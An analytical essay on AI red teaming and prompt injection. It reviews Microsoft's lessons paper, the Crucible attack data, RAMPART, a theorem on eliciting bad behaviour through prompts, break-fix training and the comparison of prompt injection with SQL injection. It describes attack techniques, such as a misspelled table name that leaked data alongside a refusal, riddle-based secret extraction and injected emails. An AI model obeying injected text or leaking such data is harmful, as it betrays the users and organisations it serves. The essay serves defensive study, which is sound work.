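More runs don't help if the score is misleading. Researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a Microsoft paper, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that these rates often don't support the comparisons people make with them. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable things and measure them accurately. For example, one study may try each attack once, while another tries it many times and counts it as successful if any try works. An attack that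 works on 5% of tries has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. Judges can also be wrong, and some are programs that only search for certain phrases. Many studies treat any refusal as safe, which is open to dispute.

### Do automated attacks work better?

The security firm Dreadnode has compared automated and manual attacks on Crucible, its platform for AI hacking puzzles. In many of these puzzles, the user has to get a language model to reveal a secret. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least part of their attack, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

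In the logs, one automated attack on a chatbot with a private database table failed 613 times before it succeeded with a misspelling of the table's name. The model refused the request but printed the table's contents in the same reply. In another challenge, a person got the secret in 12 tries by asking the model to make up a riddle about it and write out only the answer.

The 22-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of automation. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so the comparison is partly between persistent and casual users. The researchers' rules also labelled sessions with 10 or fewer requests as manual, so a visitor who gave up after two tries probably counted as a manual failure. But users had more reason to automate their attempts at hard challenges, which would lower the automated success rate.

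Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automation, but their data don't clearly support this. Users who only automated succeeded 76.9% of the time, while those who combined the two approaches succeeded 63.1% of the time. Some of the second group may have turned to automation because they had already failed by hand. Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones, though this may be because people rarely automate easy challenges.

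Crucible's software can also check whether a user has solved a challenge. That makes it useful for comparing ways of reaching a known goal, but it can't show whether automation is better at recognising a new harm.

### Turning findings into repeatable tests

In May 2026 Microsoft released RAMPART, a tool built on PyRIT that brings red teaming closer to benchmarking. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* says PyRIT is mainly for security researchers examining a finished system, while RAMPART is for engineers still building one. An engineer can turn a red-team finding into a test that runs every time the team changes the product. The test connects to the agent, attempts the attack, checks what the agent did (including which tools it used) and returns a pass or a fail.

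RAMPART produces something like a private benchmark for one product, based on failures that a red team has found in it. It can detect an old failure if it returns, but someone has to find the failure first. RAMPART's most mature tests are for cross-prompt injection. Siva Kumar said RAMPART had cut the time needed to reproduce a flaw, find variants and retest fixes from a week to hours, according to CyberScoop's *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft’s new red team combo AI agents*.

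RAMPART can run a test repeatedly and apply a rule such as "safe in at least 80% of runs". This is more realistic than a single run, but 80% would be a weak standard against a determined attacker. If an attack works one time in five, someone who tries it 10 times has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^10). Engineers can set a stricter rule, and should do so for risks like data theft.

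### Which human tasks models have taken over

Models can now do much of the routine work of an attack, including choosing a method, rewriting prompts, carrying on the conversation and writing up the results. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes how one operator used a Dreadnode agent to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, starting from goals written in ordinary language.

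Automated tools can also invent attacks. In a test on Llama 3.1 70B, *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) reports a 78% success rate using only attacks proposed by an AI agent, and 75% using only attacks developed by people. Human attackers are still useful, since the contestants in *The Attacker Moves Second* collectively succeeded in scenarios where an automated search failed.

Project Perception, which Microsoft opened for public preview in August 2026, automates more of the process. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) explains that red agents look for ways into an organisation's systems, blue agents decide which of these pose a meaningful risk, and green agents make repairs. According to Microsoft's product page, the customer still sets the limits and approves high-impact actions. In Lesson 5, deciding which risks matter was a job for people. Project Perception's agents do part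 of that job, but for security risks rather than RAI harms.

Microsoft also reports that a vulnerability-finding system using one of Perception's models scored 96% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. This "any-crash" score counts any input that crashes the software, whether through a known or new flaw. It doesn't measure how well Perception's three kinds of agents work together in a real organisation.

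Clarity, which Microsoft released alongside RAMPART, comes closer to anticipating new harms. It uses several AI reviewers to examine a planned product for security problems, human factors and other possible failures, and the product team then works through their suggestions. Microsoft gives no figures on how many real problems the reviewers find or miss.

None of these results shows that a model can replace people in defining a new kind of harm, deciding what would be offensive or dangerous in a particular culture, or judging how a distressed person would take a reply. Current models may be able to do some of this, but to find out, researchers would have to compare the models' judgements with those of experts and the people affected.

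Microsoft is recruiting more people through its External Red Team Alliance, which consists of university labs it funds and a new network of outside specialists. This partly meets the paper's call for testers from many backgrounds. Microsoft now calls outside expertise "essential" in many cases. The labs' funding may be modest, since NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000. The labs also don't have to spend the money on languages or cultures that AIRT has neglected. The specialist network is closer to what the paper recommended, but the announcement doesn't include the number of specialists who have joined or the languages they cover.

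## Whether AI systems can be made secure, and how readers took the paper

In Lesson 8, Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that engineering alone cannot solve AI safety. As an example of the opposing view, they cite Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded in 2024. SSI describes safety and capabilities as "technical problems to be solved through revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs" and plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

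But SSI is also making a point about incentives when it says its business model protects safety from short-term commercial pressure. Its statement is about the safety of a future superintelligence, while AIRT's evidence comes from copilots and chatbots already in use. An engineer could reasonably believe that today's models are insecure and that a different kind of model wouldn't be.

Bullwinkel and colleagues agree that breakthroughs are needed, but consider it unrealistic to expect them to guarantee safety. People make mistakes, and some attackers have a lot of resources. Even if a breakthrough let a developer guarantee that a system obeyed an agreed set of rules, people would later change the rules. For example, a chatbot that perfectly followed Microsoft's 2024 rules might still violate the policy on emotional entanglement that the company has since adopted.

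### The untrusted-input rule

The technical part of the argument begins at the end of Lesson 7, where the authors tell designers to assume that "if an LLM is supplied with untrusted input, it will produce arbitrary output". Designers should also assume that the model will reveal any private information in the input.

Many injected prompts fail, but a designer who follows this design rule assumes that the model will obey a malicious email. The designer then asks what damage that could do and whether the rest of the product could limit it.

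Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote in a January 2025 blog post that this sentence, "tucked away" in the paper, was the core idea for understanding the threat. He restated it to say that anyone who controls more than a few sentences of a model's input can make it output anything, including calls to tools that send data elsewhere.

### What the theorem proves

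For a theoretical basis, Bullwinkel and colleagues turn to Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Wolf and colleagues suppose that every sentence has a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour is the average score of the sentences it would produce. They then treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

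P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here α is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. The main theorem rests on three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero, however small safety training has made it.
- The bad component's average score is never above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The two components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad component, each new sentence is more probable under that component than under the good one, by a log ratio that averages more than β.

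An attacker can exploit this by feeding the model text that the bad component would be likely to write and the good one wouldn't. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by roughly e^β, so the model increasingly continues as that component would. For any small ε, some prompt brings the average score below γ + ε, and the number of sentences it needs is

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

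Because of the logarithm, making the bad component much rarer only slightly increases the number of sentences an attacker needs. Suppose that α is e^−18, or about one in 66 million, β is 6 and ε is 0.1. These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. The formula gives 3.6, so four sentences would be enough. Making the bad component another thousand times rarer would add only 6.9/6, or a little over one sentence.

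The researchers also tried the method on Llama 2 13B Chat. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave disagreeably and used its text to prompt the original. They estimated that the original model would start behaving disagreeably after about three sentences, which was close to what happened.

Bullwinkel and colleagues summarise the theory as showing that a long enough prompt can elicit any output that has a non-zero probability. This goes further than the theorem, which is about average behaviour. A prompt that makes a model rude need not make it produce a particular insult, let alone a correct recipe for a weapon. The theorem also depends on two other assumptions, so non-zero probability isn't enough. Wolf and colleagues call their mixture one way of modelling a language model, and leave the question of how well real models fit it to later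 work.

The theorem also applies to a model with fixed weights whose behaviour can change only through its prompt. Wolf and colleagues extend it to a system that generates *n* replies and picks the best behaved, which lengthens the required prompt by only (log *n*)/β. But they don't cover methods that adjust a model's internal activity while it runs, and they suggest that limits on prompt length might help. The theorem doesn't limit what a developer can do outside the model, such as denying the model access to a mailbox.

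So the theorem supports a weaker claim, that training can make bad behaviour very rare while leaving attackers able to trigger it. That is enough to support Lesson 8. But SSI could reply that the result covers one class of models and that SSI aims to build something else.

### Making attacks cost more than they yield

If no defence is perfect, defenders can still try to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Bullwinkel and colleagues borrow this aim from ordinary computer security. The arithmetic is simple if each attempt is independent:

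average cost of a success = cost of one try ÷ chance that a try succeeds.

In an example with invented numbers, each try costs 10 cents. At a success rate of 1%, the attacker needs 100 tries on average and pays $10 per success. If the developer cuts the rate to 0.01%, the attacker needs 10,000 tries and pays $1,000. An attack that earns $100 is then no longer profitable, although the system can still be broken.

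Real attackers can do better than this. Someone who finds a prompt that works can reuse or share it, and if it works on 1,000 victims, the $1,000 search costs $1 per victim. Some targets are also worth far more than $1,000. But 10,000 tries are conspicuous, so a developer who watches for failed attempts may be able to block the attacker or fix the flaw before one succeeds.

Deterring attackers by making attacks harder also does little when there is no attacker. A distressed person who receives a harmful reply wasn't deciding whether an attack was worth the effort, so making attacks harder won't protect them. For these failures, developers have to make the harmful reply itself less likely.

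Break-fix cycles can help with both problems. In such a cycle, a red team attacks a system, its developers repair what the team finds, and they repeat this until the system resists a wide range of attacks. Microsoft trained its Phi-3 models this way, as *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* describes. Each round had five stages:

1. The developers assembled safety training data, including new examples that addressed problems AIRT had reported.
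2. They trained the model on this data mixed with ordinary preference data. They used both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.
3. They ran benchmarks to choose release candidates, and checked that the safety training hadn't degraded the model's general quality.
4. AIRT, which worked independently of the training team, attacked the candidates.
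5. The developers combined the benchmark results and AIRT's findings into a list of weaknesses for the next round.

After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to a set of AIRT's prompts. If an attacker's success rate fell by the same proportion, the average cost of a success would rise fourfold, from $10 to $40 in the example above. This gain is useful but far smaller than the hundredfold increase.

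The 75% figure may also overstate the improvement. The test used AIRT's prompts, and some of the training data targeted problems AIRT had found. Haider and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test prompts out of the training data, so the improvement against new attacks could have been smaller. The later Phi-3.5-MoE was still vulnerable to role-play attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that repairs can introduce new risks. They suggest that "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders continually work together, may raise the cost of attacks more than a single round of red teaming does.

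Regulation is the third way to raise the cost of attacks. Governments can require companies to follow strict security practices and can punish attackers. The paper offers no evidence about how well either works for AI, and punishment deters attackers only if they can be caught. A legal requirement could still help when the company that pays for a defence isn't the one that suffers from an attack. Neither better training nor more red teaming would fix that problem.

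### Prompt injection and buffer overflows

Bullwinkel and colleagues end Lesson 8 with an optimistic prediction that today's prompt injections will become like the buffer overflows of the early 2000s, which defenders have largely mitigated but not eliminated. The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre where Siva Kumar is an affiliate, quoted this passage when it publicised the paper.

A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data than fits in the memory reserved for it. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker may be able to get the computer to run it as code. Prompt injection is similar, because in both cases an attacker supplies data that the system treats as instructions.

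The best argument against the prediction comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In December 2025 David C, its technical director for platforms research, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why the resemblance between the two attacks is misleading. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats a user's input as a command. Some processors offer similar protection against buffer overflows by tagging memory according to its purpose. Both protections work because databases and processors handle data differently from instructions.

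A language model doesn't separate instructions from data. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token, whether the text came from the developer or a stranger. Developers can train it to give priority to some text, or they can mark the rest as data, but the model doesn't enforce the distinction. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them.

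His post mentions Microsoft's work on marking data to make injection harder. Spotlighting is one such method. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an automated search nearly always beat it on one model, so marking data may do little to stop a persistent attacker.

But David C and AIRT give similar practical advice. He recommends conventional safeguards that restrict what a system can do, whatever the model outputs. In a simple version from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. In the email attack from Bryan's slides, this rule would stop a copilot from searching the user's mailbox for news of a merger while it was reading an outsider's message. The attacker could still inject instructions, but the copilot would have little information to leak.

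With that protection, a copilot writes less useful replies because it can't consult the mailbox. David C accepts this and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

Whether AIRT's prediction is plausible depends on what "largely mitigated" means. If it means that models will rarely follow injected instructions, the NCSC's argument is a strong reason to doubt the prediction, at least for current kinds of models. If it means that successful injections will rarely do much harm, developers could achieve it by limiting what models are allowed to do. The paper's reference to defence in depth (several layers of protection) fits the second reading better.

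There is little sign of either so far. EchoLeak got through several of Microsoft's layers of defense in 2025, and AIRT's testers reported in June 2026 that cross-prompt injection was still the most reliable way into agents. These cases don't refute the prediction, which includes the word "eventually" and sets no date. David C's history of SQL injection suggests that it could take a long time to come true. Researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made it rare, even though SQL injection, unlike prompt injection, had a clean fix. He fears that companies are now repeating the pattern by adding generative AI to most applications before designing for prompt injection.

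### How the press and specialists read the paper

News outlets drew opposite conclusions from Lesson 8. Slashdot's *Microsoft Research* (2025), a short summary of an article in The Register, was headlined "AI Systems Cannot Be Made Fully Secure". The headline fairly reports half of the lesson, and the summary mentions that defences can make attacks costlier, but it omits the prediction that defenders will largely mitigate prompt injection.

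Slashdot readers quickly pointed out that no computer can be made fully secure. One replied that competent people never talk about perfect security, and that the real issue is whether AI can be secure enough for practical use. Lesson 8 also addresses this issue, though the paper gives no threshold for "secure enough". Another reader joked that the team had shown only that Microsoft's AI can't be secured, since it had tested only Microsoft's products. The sample was limited in that way, but the theorem and the NCSC's argument apply to language models from any company.

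CRN, a trade publication for technology resellers and service providers, called the threats "Novel, But Solvable" in its headline, but Siva Kumar doesn't use the word "solvable" in the quotations it printed. He told CRN that customers were tired of high-level principles and would want to see tools, frameworks and examples. CRN's readers sell security services, so they had an obvious interest in problems they could address.

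In the brief *On Generative AI Security*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) listed the eight lessons and called them more useful than the "three takeaways" in Microsoft's blog post about the paper. One of his readers asked why Lesson 8 was at the bottom "like a throwaway line" when it defines the whole problem. Another, Clive Robinson, argued that automated testing mostly finds variations on known attacks, and that developers should fix whole classes of flaw instead of single instances. David C thinks such a fix may be impossible inside the model for prompt injection. The nearest substitute is to restrict the model's privileges.

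Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, used the paper as a warning in *LLMs amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones*, quoting Lessons 7 and 8 with the comment "Even Microsoft sees it". He argued that easily jailbroken agents will cause massive harm and that the UK was making a huge mistake by planning to spread AI through society. The paper supports his premise that agents will remain open to attack. His conclusion also depends on how much harm would follow and what benefits the UK would give up, neither of which AIRT studied.

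### Is red teaming "security theater"?

Some academics have doubts about red teaming itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which examined six public cases, including Microsoft's testing of Bing Chat, and surveyed 104 research papers. It found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what a team should report. Only three of the six cases came with public examples of harmful behaviour. Testers found problems in all six, but none of the cases led to a decision not to release the model.

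The researchers concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a show of safety that mainly reassures regulators and the public. They still saw value in red teaming, which in every case had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. But they worried that policymakers were relying on such a loosely defined practice. A 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times.

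AIRT's paper answers part of this criticism. It states that red teaming can't guarantee safety, and its threat model ontology identifies the attacker, the weakness and the possible harm. Feffer and colleagues also listed questions that red teams should answer, and the paper leaves some of them unanswered. It doesn't give the time, money or computing power that an operation takes, or a standard for judging whether one has succeeded, nor does it report success rates.

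The charge about releases is more serious. Feffer and colleagues suspect that a conflict of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a product be blocked, while outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to block it. None of the five case studies in the AIRT paper involves a cancelled or delayed release. When it announced the paper, Microsoft described red teaming as only the first step in dealing with risks, so readers can't tell whether a bad finding can stop a launch. The best evidence that AIRT's work isn't just for show is the Phi-3 project, where its findings were used in the next round of training before the models were released.

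Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make a different complaint in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They see red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that AI companies have reduced to a search for flaws in models. In their view, a red team should work on a product from its proposal to its retirement, and should first ask whether the problem needs AI at all.

Majumdar and colleagues cite the AIRT paper to support their point that many red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it, which is the message of Lessons 2 and 7. That criticism mostly does not apply to AIRT, since most of the products it tested were systems and some of its best findings came from ordinary software.

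The paper is more open to criticism on timing. AIRT mostly tests products that teams have already built, when dropping the idea would be expensive. Under Lesson 1, testers start by asking what harm a product could do. A team could ask this before writing any code, but the paper uses the question to choose attacks. Microsoft's newer planning tool, Clarity, moves some of this questioning to the design stage.
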